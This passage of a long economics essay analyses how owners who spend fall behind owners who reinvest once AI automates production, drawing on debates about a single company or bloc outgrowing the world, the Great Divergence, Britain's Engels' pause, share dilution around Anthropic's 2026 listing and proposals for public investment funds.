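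Davidson answered that engineers elsewhere would have AI too. People copying a technology have clues that its inventors lacked, so AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing. He also thought companies spread more knowledge by selling and publishing than spies do by stealing. Kokotajlo agreed that copying would nearly keep pace if every country had equally good AI. But he expected a country six months behind to be far slower at research, perhaps a hundred times slower during the fastest phase.

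Davidson accepted that such a large gap could prevent copying for a while. But he expected improvements in AI software to run out eventually, after which the laggards would have similar AI and perhaps years of industrial growth in which to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial booms to overlap, so the leader would already own most of the useful industry by the time the laggards had similar AI.

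The outcome depends on how many times industrial output doubles during the lead. If two economies are equal except that one starts six months earlier, and output doubles every year, the early starter ends up 41 percent larger. If output doubles every month, it ends up 64 times as large. A six-month lead is decisive only if factories can copy themselves within weeks. Binder expects the first doubling of the whole economy's output to take several years. Kokotajlo would reply that AI far smarter than people could invent much faster ways to build, which Binder's estimate deliberately leaves out.

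### Shedding the weaker half

Members of a winning bloc would have reason to worry about each other. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. If 51 of them trade only among themselves, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25. After seven rounds, only two people are left in the bloc. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join the first round.

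He doubts that it would stop a determined bloc. Democracies that united against autocracies might have no comparable reason to split again, and AI might help members make promises they could not break. A single country's government can stop half of its economy from breaking away. Some groups would take the risk, as people who stage coups do.

The same logic could apply to owners within a country, if nobody enforced the country's laws on them. Ada and other owners who together hold most of the capital could trade only with one another. They would have a reason to leave Ben out even if he were rich, because whatever he consumes adds nothing to the group's growth.

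### One company against everyone else

Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow the world, but still finds it "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by being first to automate its own research, and then buying most of the world's computing power, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. Because AI would do far more thinking than people, the monopoly would give the company control of nearly all of the world's mental work.

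The company would still lack factories, power stations and robots. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times its yearly output. The company could buy only a tiny fraction of that, so it would have to build capital that copies itself before a rival matched its AI. Davidson generously assumes it starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months. If that capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, or 56 percent of the combined total.

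| Time for the capital to double | Company's capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 4 months | $4.8 trillion | 2.9 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

The monthly doubling is the weakest assumption. Davidson bet against it because he expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, much as Binder does. Even with a doubling every four months, the fast end of Binder's range for improved production methods, the company would end with about 1 percent of what everyone else owns.

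Errors elsewhere in the calculation matter less. The company needs two more doublings if it starts with $250 billion, and about three fewer if only a tenth of the world's capital is useful for further growth. When capital doubles monthly, either change moves the result by two or three months.

Doublings might also get faster as the company learned from what it built. If the growth rate doubled each time the capital grew eightfold, the company could start with a doubling time of 2.4 months and still pass $400 trillion within nine months. If its first doubling time were a year, it would need 3.7 years.

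Davidson later decided that he had started his comparison of the company and the rest of the world too early. He had reasoned that once the rest of the world also had AGI, its larger stock of capital would let it build more machines, learn more from building them and pull ahead. This assumed that learning depends only on how many machines people have built, not on how good their AI is. If smarter AI learns more from each machine, the company can keep its advantage until the rapid improvement in AI software ends and rivals catch up. The company would then start building with much better AI and after more time to experiment with robots.

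He still bet against the company. In the version he found most plausible, the company had a six-month lead and $250 billion of capital, which doubled in the first month and then faster. If its capital kept doubling only once a month, the company would end the six months with $16 trillion, or 4 percent of the rest of the world's capital.

Existing companies could also hold out for a large part of the gains. ASML, for instance, could wait six months and deal with a rival of the leading company instead. Kokotajlo thought the leading company could buy ASML or pay its suppliers to build the same machines, but Davidson expected that to take many months. A government would have strong reasons to step in, because a company with that much industry could turn it into military power. The company does have an advantage over a country, because its managers can refuse any sale that would help others catch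 up.

### Spending beside a head start

If a company did manage to double its capital every month, other owners would gain little ground by reinvesting. Suppose everyone else owns $400 trillion and earns 10 percent a year. After nine months, the company would own 56 percent of all capital if they spent their whole return, and 54 percent if they reinvested all of it.

The company's own spending would matter just as little. If its owners consumed 4 percent of their wealth a year, they would finish with $497 trillion instead of $512 trillion, a delay of a little over a day.

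If two owners are otherwise equal, the one who starts one doubling earlier is twice as rich. An owner who consumes 4 percent of their wealth each year takes 17 years to fall that far behind one who reinvests everything. Starting a year late therefore sets an owner back as much as 17 years of such consumption if capital doubles every year, and starting a month late does the same if it doubles every month.

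If the company spent half of its *income*, it would still fall far behind owners who reinvested all of theirs. Its capital would double every two months, and it would finish with $23 trillion.

Spending can also keep shrinking an owner's lead after the head start is over. Suppose capital doubles every year, and one owner is 41 percent richer than an otherwise equal rival because it started six months earlier. If the early owner then spends 4 percent of its wealth a year and the rival spends nothing, the rival catches up in less than nine years.

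## What does the Great Divergence show about the speed of share loss?

One group of countries has already outgrown most of the world, though far more slowly than in Davidson's scenarios. From about 1800, north-western Europe and the countries its emigrants settled, above all the United States, pulled ahead of China, India and most other places. Economic historians call this the Great Divergence, a name that became common after Kenneth Pomeranz used it as a book title in 2000. Rough output figures exist for both sides, so we can compare their growth gap with the one between Ben and Ada.

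### From a third of world output to a twentieth

The figures come from the Maddison Project, which continues the economist Angus Maddison's effort to estimate every country's output as far back as records allow. The latest version, Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2024), covers 169 countries up to 2022. Brilliant Maps' *7 Maps Comparing US GDP In 1820 vs 2025* (2025) gives the Project's estimates of output in 1820, in 2011 prices, as $336 billion for China, $197 billion for India, $70 billion for Britain and $27 billion for the United States.

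Published estimates put China's share of world output in 1820 at 32 or 33 percent. The output levels that give China 33 percent give India 19 percent, Britain 7 percent and the United States just under 3 percent. Older estimates in MDWiki's *List of countries by largest historical GDP* give the United States only 1.8 percent.

The 1913 and 1950 columns below combine older output levels from another copy of the *List of countries by largest historical GDP* with the American share, which sets the scale for the other countries. That share was 18.9 percent in 1913 and, according to The Wire's *Who Was Most Dominant in World Trade*, 27 percent just after the Second World War.

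| Share of world output | 1820 | 1913 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 33% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| India | about 19% | 7.5% | 4.1% |
| Britain | about 7% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| United States | 2–3% | 18.9% | 27% |

India's 19 percent is the least reliable figure in the table. In a chapter for the OECD, Bolt and van Zanden rate the quality of the 1820 estimates as moderate for western Europe and East Asia but low for South Asia. Figures for earlier years are even less reliable. According to the UCLA NAID Center's *Methodology for NAID AI Agent*, Maddison noted that he had direct observations for only 6 to 14 countries before 1820.

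Prices are another source of error, because a haircut or a sack of rice costs less in a poor country than in a rich one. Bolt and van Zanden (2024), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, compared three ways of correcting for this. They kept Maddison's 1990 price comparison for the earlier period. Using the 2011 comparison instead did not improve the historical estimates, and combining all the comparisons made since 1950 produced income estimates for many countries that were too low to keep people alive.

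The economic historian Gregory Clark thought Maddison's pre-1820 estimates put people too close to bare survival, Silicon Canals reports. Other critics have argued that the data cannot show when China fell behind. In reply, van Zanden and Ma (2017), in *What Makes Maddison Right*, defended Maddison's work as an attempt to improve the estimates, not to make final ones.

### A gap of less than two points a year

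If we treat China as one side and the rest of the world as the other, we can use the time formula to find the gap between their growth rates. Maddison found that China's share fell from a third to a twentieth between 1820 and 1952, which lowers its logit (the logarithm of the share's odds) by 2.25. Dividing by 132 years gives a gap of 1.7 percentage points a year. The table's figures for 1820 and 1950 give 1.8 points.

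China's share fell at a steady pace. It was 17.3 percent in 1870, which implies a gap of 1.7 points a year up to then. The gap was 1.8 points a year from 1870 to 1913 and 1.9 from 1913 to 1950, even though those years included the end of the empire, a civil war and a Japanese invasion.

Errors in the 1820 figures have a limited effect on the estimated growth gap because they are spread over 130 years. If China's true share was 25 percent and not 33, the gap would be 1.5 points a year. Comparing two countries avoids the need for a world total. China produced 4.8 times as much as Britain in 1820 and 0.7 times as much in 1950, which also gives a gap of 1.5 points a year.

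Population growth explains part of the American rise. From 1820 to 1950, American output grew about 2.3 points a year faster than the rest of the world's. The difference was more than 3 points a year in the first fifty years, when immigrants and settlers were arriving quickly. To leave population out, we can compare income per head. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, estimate that the richest countries were about five times as rich as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as rich in 1950, a difference in growth of at least 1.4 points a year.

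Britain's rise was also slow. Forethought cites an eightfold increase in Britain's share of world output during the Industrial Revolution. That share was already about 7 percent in 1820, and an eightfold rise from there would have given Britain more than half of world output, so most of the increase must have come earlier. An eightfold rise over two centuries would need a growth gap of only about 1 percentage point a year.

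These gaps are smaller than the 3.9 points a year that Ben initially lost to Ada. Still, someone born in China in 1820 who lived to seventy would have seen Chinese output fall by about 70 percent relative to the rest of the world's. The next table shows how long the same changes would take with larger gaps.

| Growth gap | Falling from a third to a twentieth, as China did | Rising from 1.8 to 27 percent, as the United States did |
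|---|---|---|
| What happened | 132 years, at 1.7 points | 130 years, at 2.3 points |
| 4 points | 56 years | 75 years |
| 15 points | 15 years | 20 years |
| 50 points | 4.5 years | 6 years |

The last two gaps, 15 and 50 points a year, are how much more slowly Ben's wealth would grow than Ada's if he spent half his income at returns of 30 and 100 percent. Starting in 1820, China's share of world output would have fallen to a twentieth by about 1835 at the 15-point gap and by 1825 at the 50-point gap.

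The table measures output, which differs from wealth. A railway in Argentina adds to Argentine output even if investors in London own it, so the figures understate how much British savers gained.

### What opened the gap

Pomeranz argued that the Yangzi delta, the richest part of China, was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century. In his account, Britain pulled ahead because it had coal close to its workshops and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas. Without those imports, it would have needed far more land at home.

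Other historians put more weight on incentives to invent. Robert Allen notes in *Engels' pause* (2009) that British wages were higher than almost anywhere else in Europe or Asia. In other work, he argues that these high wages, together with cheap coal, made labour-saving machines worth inventing. In the 1760s, weavers in England and India used similar looms. By the late nineteenth century, British and American mills used power looms, while weavers in poorer countries still worked by hand.

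A third group emphasises institutions, such as a parliament that could stop the king from seizing property or refusing to pay his debts. A fourth emphasises empire. Bursa's *How Economic Powers Have Changed in 200 Years* reports that the British Empire, whose most important possession was India, produced 23.8 percent of world output at its peak in 1845. Force therefore contributed to the Divergence, whereas Ada gains on Ben without using force.

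Newer estimates for China complicate Pomeranz's dates. Two independent teams, one led by Stephen Broadberry, found that Chinese income per head fell by about a third in the eighteenth century and barely changed in the nineteenth, according to Bolt and van Zanden's OECD chapter. China was therefore losing ground before steam power mattered much. Incomes differed widely between regions, so the Yangzi delta may have kept up for longer than the country as a whole.

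Saving also played a part. Allen calculates that British investment rose from about 6 percent of national output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s and 1840s. If each pound invested earned between 10 and 20 percent a year, investing an extra 5 percent of output would have added between half a point and one point to annual growth. If we assume that China kept investing about 6 percent of its output, saving could account for a third to two thirds of its 1.5-point gap in annual growth with Britain.

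That sum overstates the effect of saving, because returns stayed high only while inventors kept finding uses for the money. When Allen ran his model of the British economy with productivity growing at its pre-industrial rate, the economy did not grow. He estimates that output per worker grew by 1.12 percent a year from 1830 to 1860. Better technology contributed 0.94 points and extra capital per worker 0.37, while less land per worker subtracted 0.19.

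The Great Divergence is therefore mainly evidence about unequal returns, whereas Ben's gap comes from spending. The same time formula applies to both, so the Divergence is a fair guide to how quickly a gap of a given size changes shares, but a poor guide to how large a gap spending creates.

### British owners who saved

Changes within Britain are closer to the contest between Ada and Ben. In 1845, Friedrich Engels described an England whose industrialists grew rich while its workers owned nothing and lived from one wage to the next. Allen named the period after him. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent but real wages rose by only 12 percent. The profit rate before depreciation rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent. Owners of capital received about 20 percent of national income in the late eighteenth century and over 40 percent by the middle of the nineteenth.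 Workers' share fell from about 60 percent to about 50 percent, and landowners' share also fell.

Household budgets from the time suggest that workers on average saved nothing. Allen estimates that capitalists saved about 20 percent of their profits and landowners about 14 percent of their rents. If profits and rents are each a fifth of national income, total saving is 6.7 percent of income. If profits rise to two fifths and rents fall to a tenth, saving rises to 9.2 percent, even though each group saves the same share as before. Saving rises because income has moved to the people who save the most, as it did in the example where spenders at first owned 90 percent of an economy.

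In Allen's explanation, the inventions that spread through industry after 1800 let each worker do more, which affected owners as if more workers had arrived and needed equipment. Every new job in a growing town also required housing and streets, and few industries could replace workers with machines. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2 in 1810, far below 1. Capital was therefore scarce, so its return and its share of income rose.

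Capitalists then invested part of their larger profits. By the middle of the century, they had built up enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with productivity. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew by 123 percent and output per worker by 90 percent. By about 1900, workers had regained their share of income from before the pause.

Allen set his model to match the division of income in 1770 and 1860, using no data on the division in between. The model still reproduced the timing of the change, which is good evidence for his account. When he removed population growth from the model, wages kept up with output almost from the start, because owners no longer had to equip so many new workers.

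Some economic historians doubt that owners gained so much. Crafts found in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* that labour's share of national income changed little. The amount of food and clothing that workers' pay could buy grew more slowly than output, but their pay kept pace with the value of what they produced. Clark thinks manual workers gained more than the average person. Allen replies that even Clark's figures show a pause in wage growth, though a milder one. If Crafts is right, British savers paid for the new factories without taking much of anyone else's share of income, and the period is a much weaker precedent.

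Even on Allen's figures, the savers consumed about four fifths of their profits, which was a lot by Ada's standards. Suppose a mill owner in 1850 earned 20 percent a year on his capital and saved a fifth of his profits. His savings would add 4 percent to his capital each year, but about 2.4 percent would wear out, so it would grow by roughly 1.5 percent. A rival who earned the same return and reinvested all of it would grow his capital by more than 17 percent. That gap of about 16 points is nine times the gap between China and the rest of the world.

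Few people could have taken the rival's place, because Allen's measure of profit includes the owner's reward for running a business well, and an idle investor could earn only a much lower rate of interest. A faithful AI adviser could remove that obstacle by running the mill for any owner. Gaps this large might then become common if some owners were willing to live on very little.

The time formula applies to the owners' share of income as well as to wealth. The logit of that share rose by about 1.5 points a year during the pause. At that speed, owners would have received 90 percent of British income by the early twenty-first century. Instead, the rise stopped after a few decades and workers regained their share, because people were still needed to run the machines and accumulation therefore raised wages. Full automation would remove that check, so a similar shift could continue.

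### Catching up by copying

China's lost share came back faster than it had gone. It was still about 5 percent of world output in 1976, according to Dennis Wong of the *South China Morning Post*. By 2025 it had reached 21.8 percent, Bursa reports. The gap in China's favour over those 49 years averaged 3.4 points a year, almost twice the gap that had worked against it. India's share rose from 4.1 percent in 1950 to 9 percent in 2025, a gap of 1.1 points a year in its favour. (The 2025 figures use newer price comparisons than those for earlier years, so the calculation is approximate.)

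This kind of catch-up depends on underused labour and on suitable schools, laws and habits. Investors can earn more from a machine where there are many workers and few machines, so they have a reason to send it to a poor country.

Korinek and Stiglitz argued that full automation would end this catch-up, because a robot would earn no more in a poor country than in a rich one. Some countries might still catch up because they own something that robots need. Trammell and Patel point to the data centres that American firms are building in the Gulf states because of their oil. But natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources. Even if the poorest countries owned all the world's resources, their share of world income would probably take a long time to pass 5 percent.

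Copying would still work after full automation, but it would do less to restore a lost share. Suppose a country's factories produce half as much per dollar of capital as the leader's. If the country copies the leader's methods, its output doubles. After that, if both countries reinvest the same fraction of their income, they grow equally fast. To keep growing faster than the leader for decades, as China did, the country would also have to reinvest a larger fraction.

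Copying would not help Ben at all, because Ada has no better technology for him to imitate.

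## Can owners who spend keep pace by holding shares in the fastest-growing firms?

Ben cannot gain on Ada by copying her, but he can buy shares in the companies she owns. If a few companies produce most of the growth, anyone who holds their shares earns their return without building a factory or running a laboratory. Shares can therefore help an owner who has been stuck with poorer investments, but they help much less with the ground he loses by spending.

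### What a share passes on

A share is a claim on a fraction of a company. When the company reinvests its profits, each share becomes a claim on a larger business, and its price normally rises. In effect, the company saves for the shareholder. Ben remains a reinvesting principal as long as he doesn't sell shares or spend dividends.

Suppose Ada and Ben each hold 1,000 shares in a company whose share price grows by 60 percent a year. Ada never sells. Ben sells shares continuously, at a rate of 4 percent of his remaining shares per year, to pay for his spending. He has 670 shares left after ten years and 135 after fifty. His wealth is therefore 67 percent of Ada's after ten years and 14 percent after fifty, however fast the price grows.

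Dividends make no difference. If the company pays out 4 percent of its value each year, Ben can spend the money and keep all 1,000 shares. But Ada uses her dividends to buy more shares and has 1,492 after ten years.

Owners who spend can keep pace by holding faster-growing shares only if the owners who reinvest hold slower-growing ones. If Ben's shares return 4 percentage points a year more than the investments of Ada, who spends nothing, he can spend 4 percent of his wealth a year and stay level with her. Once she buys the same shares, his spending makes him fall behind.

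### How new shares dilute old ones

A company can also create new shares, which reduces the fraction of the company that each existing share represents. Suppose a company has a billion shares worth $100 each, and Ben owns 10 million of them, or 1 percent. If it sells 100 million new shares at $100, Ben's stake falls to 0.91 percent. But the company now has an extra $10 billion in cash, so his shares are still worth $1 billion.

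If the company instead gives those 100 million shares to its founders and staff and gets nothing extra in return, each share is worth about $91, and Ben loses $91 million. In practice his loss is smaller, because staff who receive shares usually accept lower cash pay.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, issued many new shares when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sold only about 1.4 percent of his holding, but his fraction of the company's main class of stock fell from 3.6 to 3.2 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Most of that fall came from shares the company sold for cash, and that sale cost him nothing if the price was fair.

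Google's parent, Alphabet, increased its stake in Anthropic from about 12.6 to 13.7 percent. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Alphabet led a $26 billion purchase of shares alongside the public offering. An owner must invest more to keep the same percentage of a company that is raising money, and someone who spends his whole income has nothing left to invest.

More dilution is to come. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at the offer price of $83 a share at about $1.1 trillion on existing shares and $1.5 trillion fully diluted. The second figure also counts shares that the company may have to issue later, for example to staff with stock options and to lenders whose loans can turn into stock. Someone who owned 1 percent of the existing shares would own about 0.73 percent if all these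 claims became shares. Part of that loss would be offset, because the company receives money when people exercise options and no longer has to repay loans that become stock.

Dilution can make shareholders as a group lose ground even if they never spend. Suppose the total value of all companies grows by 30 percent a year, but each year new shares worth 2 percent of the total go to founders and staff. Existing shareholders' wealth then grows by only 28 percent a year, and their share of the total halves every 35 years. If they also spend 4 percent of their wealth a year, their share halves in under 12 years. If Ada and Ben hold the same shares, dilution doesn't make Ben lose ground to Ada, but they both lose ground to the founders.

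Full automation might end much of this loss. Trammell and Patel note that a significant part of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand very rapidly. Founders and early employees own much of these firms, so the biggest new fortunes don't all go to those who were already the biggest investors. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once the entrepreneurs are machines that people can own and bequeath. Existing owners would then keep more of the gains, and people who own nothing would lose one of their few ways to get rich.

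### Owning only part of the boom

An owner may hold shares in the fastest-growing companies but too few to keep pace. Suppose a group of fast-growing companies earns 60 percent a year and an index of public shares earns 20 percent, both compounded continuously (equivalent to annual rates of 82 and 22 percent). Ada has all her wealth in the fast-growing companies and spends nothing. Ben starts with equal wealth but puts only a fraction x of it into those companies and the rest into the index.

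The result depends on whether Ben *rebalances*, which means regularly selling whatever has grown most in order to restore his original mix. If he never rebalances, his wealth as a fraction of Ada's after t years is

x + (1 − x) × e^(−0.4 × t)

If he rebalances constantly, it is

e^(−0.4 × (1 − x) × t)

The table gives Ben's wealth as a percentage of Ada's. In the last column he also spends 4 percent of his wealth a year, taking the same fraction from each holding.

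| Starting fraction in fast companies | Rebalances? | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 20 years, with spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 22% | 12% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 10% | Yes | 17% | 3% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| 50% | No | 57% | 51% | 50% | 22% |
| 50% | Yes | 37% | 14% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 100% | – | 100% | 100% | 100% | 45% |

If Ben never rebalances, his holding in the fast companies grows as quickly as Ada's. His index holding becomes too small to matter, and he ends up with x times her wealth. His loss is large but happens only once. If he rebalances, he keeps moving money from companies that earn 60 percent to companies that earn 20 percent, so he never stops losing ground.

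This example leaves out a good reason to rebalance, which is that some of the fast companies might fail. An owner who had moved half his money elsewhere would still have that half. Ben has to choose between rebalancing, which protects his wealth if the boom disappoints, and staying in the fast companies, which protects his share if the boom doesn't disappoint.

He could also try to pay for his spending from the index alone and never sell the fast shares. This works if he spends a fixed amount. But if he starts with half his money in each holding and spends 4 percent of his total wealth a year, the index money runs out in less than six years, because his spending rises with the value of the fast shares.

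### Who owns the shares

Most American households own very little stock. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023, the richest 1 percent owned 54 percent of the public stock held by households. The next 9 percent owned 39 percent, the next 40 percent owned 6 percent, and the poorest half owned 1 percent. On average, a household in the top 1 percent therefore owned about 2,700 times as much stock as one in the bottom half.

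The bottom nine tenths of households together held 7 percent of such shares. If all income came from these shares, and these households' holdings grew 4 percentage points a year more slowly than the top tenth's, they would receive only 1 percent of income after fifty years. With a gap of 15 points, that would take thirteen years.

Private companies are harder still for most people to buy. Trammell and Patel report that these companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 percent since 2000. That means the capital of private companies grew about 4 percentage points a year faster than that of public ones, which is as fast as an owner who spends nothing gains on one who spends 4 percent of wealth a year. Returns may explain only some of the rise, because companies that put off listing also add to the private total.

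Suppose private companies earned 60 percent a year from now on, public ones earned 20 percent, and none of the private companies ever listed. Public companies would fall from 81 percent of corporate capital to half in less than four years, and to 7 percent after ten. Someone who held the whole public index and never sold a share would see their share of corporate capital shrink at the same rate. But successful companies often list, and the two largest listings in history took place in 2026.

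### Buying into the AI companies in late 2026

SpaceX, which by then owned the AI developer xAI, listed in June at a value of about $1.77 trillion. Anthropic followed on 19 November. Together they moved nearly $3 trillion of stock into the public market, so the 19 percent figure may already be out of date.

Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the shares on offer for ordinary investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Those shares were worth about $16 billion at the offer price, or 1.5 percent of the company. Everyone else had to buy in the open market. The shares opened at $111.50 and fell to about $95 by the afternoon (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). By then, investors who bought at the offer price were up 14 percent, and those who bought at the opening price were down 15 percent.

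A buyer's return depends on the price and on how fast the company grows. The Tech Portal cites one analyst who expected the shares to reach $155 within two years. If that proves right, someone who paid $83 will earn 31 percent a year, and someone who paid $111.50 will earn less than 17 percent. If everyone already expects a company to grow quickly, the price will reflect that, and new shareholders may earn no more than they would elsewhere. An owner can beat the market with a fast-growing company only by buying it before others expect the growth, or while the law or the company keeps other buyers out.

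Early investors in Anthropic had a chance to keep pace this way. Asianet Newsable reports that the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures invested about $1 billion from 2023 onwards and had a stake worth $14 billion before the listing. An owner who missed a fourteenfold gain on his whole fortune would be as far behind an owner who made it as if he had spent 4 percent of his wealth a year for 66 years.

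Ordinary shareholders got a little of Anthropic's growth by owning Amazon and Alphabet. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026, but that was only about 0.6 percent of Amazon's market value in November. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, the Anthropic stake made up roughly 5 percent of Amazon's value and about 4 percent of Alphabet's just before the listing. If Anthropic returned 60 percent a year and the rest of Amazon returned 20 percent, Amazon's shareholders would at first earn about 22 percent.

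A listing also gives the public a return without control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust appoints a majority of the board. This doesn't matter to Ben if he only wants money for medical care. But if he wants a say in what the company's AI systems do, he couldn't get one even by voting with every other public shareholder.

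### Do owners of old capital miss the new?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that people who own capital before a technological revolution usually won't own the capital that matters after it. He applies this to a future in which independent AI systems trade for themselves, but several of his reasons also apply when every AI system faithfully serves an owner.

The most important of these reasons is that different assets become valuable. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital was mostly farmland, and afterwards it was increasingly factories, mines and railways. New companies built much of the new capital, often by starting with a small loan and reinvesting profits, so outsiders had few chances to buy in. A fund that held every established business would have missed these companies.

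Owners of old assets also have trouble charging newcomers the full value that newcomers get from those assets. A landlord who rented a field to a farmer knew roughly what it would yield and could take most of the surplus as rent. He did not know how much a cotton mill on the same field would earn, and the mill owner could rent from someone else, so much of the gain went to the mill owner.

Millidge concludes that existing owners can't keep their share of a growing economy unless they capture all of the new value. He argues that even a 1 percent shortfall would compound, and he thinks existing owners today probably capture less than half of it.

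How fast existing owners lose ground depends heavily on how much of the return on their capital goes to newcomers. If they start with all the wealth and a fixed fraction of the return goes to newcomers, their share falls as if they had spent that fraction of their income. By the time total wealth has grown a thousandfold, they hold 93 percent of it if 1 percent of the return goes to newcomers, half if 10 percent does, and 3 percent if 50 percent does. Their share halves after a hundred doublings of total wealth in the first case and after two in the last.

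No one has measured this leak directly, and economists disagree about how easy it is to own a share of everything. In his interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel suggested that ordinary people could do so only for a short period, from the invention of index funds until about five years ago. He said that a tiny part of the economy of a century ago went on to create most of today's value, and that a family with no stake in that part would have seen its wealth stagnate.

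Trammell thought indexing was already not that hard. He noted that, leaving out tiny firms, well under 20 percent of the value of American companies is private, and he expected AI to make going public cheaper. Anthropic's listing five months later supported him on one point, but early investors had already made most of their gains by then.

Imas thought the answer depends on who gets the profits from AI. Electricity mostly enriched the companies that used it, so someone who owned a broad range of businesses shared in the gains. Social media platforms, by contrast, kept most of the money themselves. Trammell and Patel expect AI to be more like electricity, because the profits from new technologies have usually gone to the owners of whatever the technology makes more useful. Railways, for example, mainly enriched people who had goods to transport.

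Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* has similar doubts and favors index funds over a bet on today's AI companies, since IBM did not end up dominating the computer age, nor Yahoo the internet. If growth is enormous, an average return will make a saver very rich, whereas a saver who picks the wrong companies could miss the boom altogether. This advice suits an owner who cares about absolute wealth, but it is less useful to one who wants to keep up with Ada if she has bought into the private companies that the index leaves out.

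### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Millidge's main historical evidence is the decline of the landowning aristocracy. Around 1800, European aristocrats owned most of the capital and largely controlled politics, and the new industries badly needed investment. Within one or two centuries, the aristocrats were at best a minor force.

The British figures support him on the direction of the change. Allen's estimates imply that landowners received about a fifth of national income in the late eighteenth century and about a tenth by the middle of the nineteenth. Their income therefore grew roughly 1.2 percentage points a year more slowly than everyone else's. That gap is less than a third of what an owner loses by spending 4 percent of wealth a year, but it arose in an economy that was growing slowly by the standards of a boom.

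Landowners lost ground partly because they missed the new industries and partly because, by Allen's estimates, they saved a little less of their income than capitalists did. Even a landowner who had sold his estate and bought mills would have lost ground to a mill owner who saved more of his income.

Critics of Millidge's argument reply that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. That fits with how slowly English families with rare surnames lost their wealth. But a family can stay rich while its share of the country's wealth falls sharply. If a country's wealth grows a hundredfold and a duke's estate grows tenfold, his heirs are far richer than he was but hold a tenth of his share. Millidge himself thinks that many aristocrats' descendants live better than their ancestors did.

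The families people remember are also a small and lucky sample. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles, about 2 percent of its people, while England and Scotland together had only 322 peers in 1707. Many noble families elsewhere lost their land to revolutions, wars or land reform, which no choice of investments would have prevented. The record therefore gives reason to worry about both new kinds of capital and confiscation, but it doesn't show which did more damage.

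### Would an AI adviser solve the problem?

Davidson, replying to Kulveit's criticism of his notes on gradual disempowerment, argued that people wouldn't have to rely on index funds because their AI systems could look for promising new companies for them, as venture capitalists do for rich clients today. He thought this would fail only if the AI were badly misaligned, meaning that it didn't do what its owner wanted.

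David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, answered that the law was the obstacle, since most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with a good adviser. He suggested this was mostly an unintended result of rules that protect consumers and discourage companies from going public.

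The public can now invest in two of those three companies, but his point still applies to the years before a company lists. Anthropic started in 2021, so the public waited more than five years to invest in it. If companies doubled in value every year and still took that long to list, outsiders would miss about five doublings in each.

Another participant replied that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they wouldn't help AI systems outgrow humans. The rules would favour people who could legally invest and had their own AI advisers. Duvenaud agreed that the law would shut out most AI systems too, but he thought the few inside a successful company could copy themselves and exploit their position quickly. If AI faithfully serves its owners, that advantage goes to the company's shareholders, whom Ben needs to keep up with.

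Kulveit's objection about property rights applies even if Ben owns shares in the fastest-growing firms. Kulveit argued that people depend more on the state to enforce their claims once their income comes from capital. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. Duvenaud answered that a worker who loses his savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses his pension might starve.

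After full automation, an owner who lost half his shares to a new law would be in the same position as the pensioner. No adviser could help him catch up with the other owners while they earned the same return as he did.

### Funds that buy for everyone

Small owners can reach the same investments as Ada by pooling their money. Singapore already does this for its citizens through GIC, a state investment fund that had put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic before the listing, according to Asianet Newsable. Trammell suggested that poorer countries could set up similar funds to buy into the supply chains that matter for AI, or subsidise their citizens' share purchases. He thought they should begin soon, because they have the least saved.

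Governments could also open the companies to more investors. Trammell and Patel suggest loosening the rules for public firms, tightening them for private ones, or taxing the two at different rates. They also mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom's more extreme proposal to merge the leading AI projects into one or a few enormous public companies and regulate them like utilities.

Someone would still have to choose what a public fund buys. Imas called this the main problem with the idea, despite preferring to give people capital rather than cheques that a later government could stop. Patel asked what would happen if the fund bought Anthropic and an unknown robotics company took over the market instead. A fund that bought a little of everything, including private companies, would reduce that risk.

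The fund would also need a rule for how much to pay out. The next table compares several funds with Ada, who still earns 60 percent and spends nothing.

| What the fund owns | What it pays out each year | Growth gap with Ada | Wealth relative to Ada's halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast companies (60% return) | 3% of its value | 3 points | 23 years |
| Fast companies | 5% of its value | 5 points | 14 years |
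| Fast companies | Half its return | 30 points | 2.3 years |
| Fast companies | Its whole return | 60 points | 1.2 years |
| Public index (20% return) | Nothing | 40 points | 1.7 years |
| Public index | 5% of its value | 45 points | 1.5 years |

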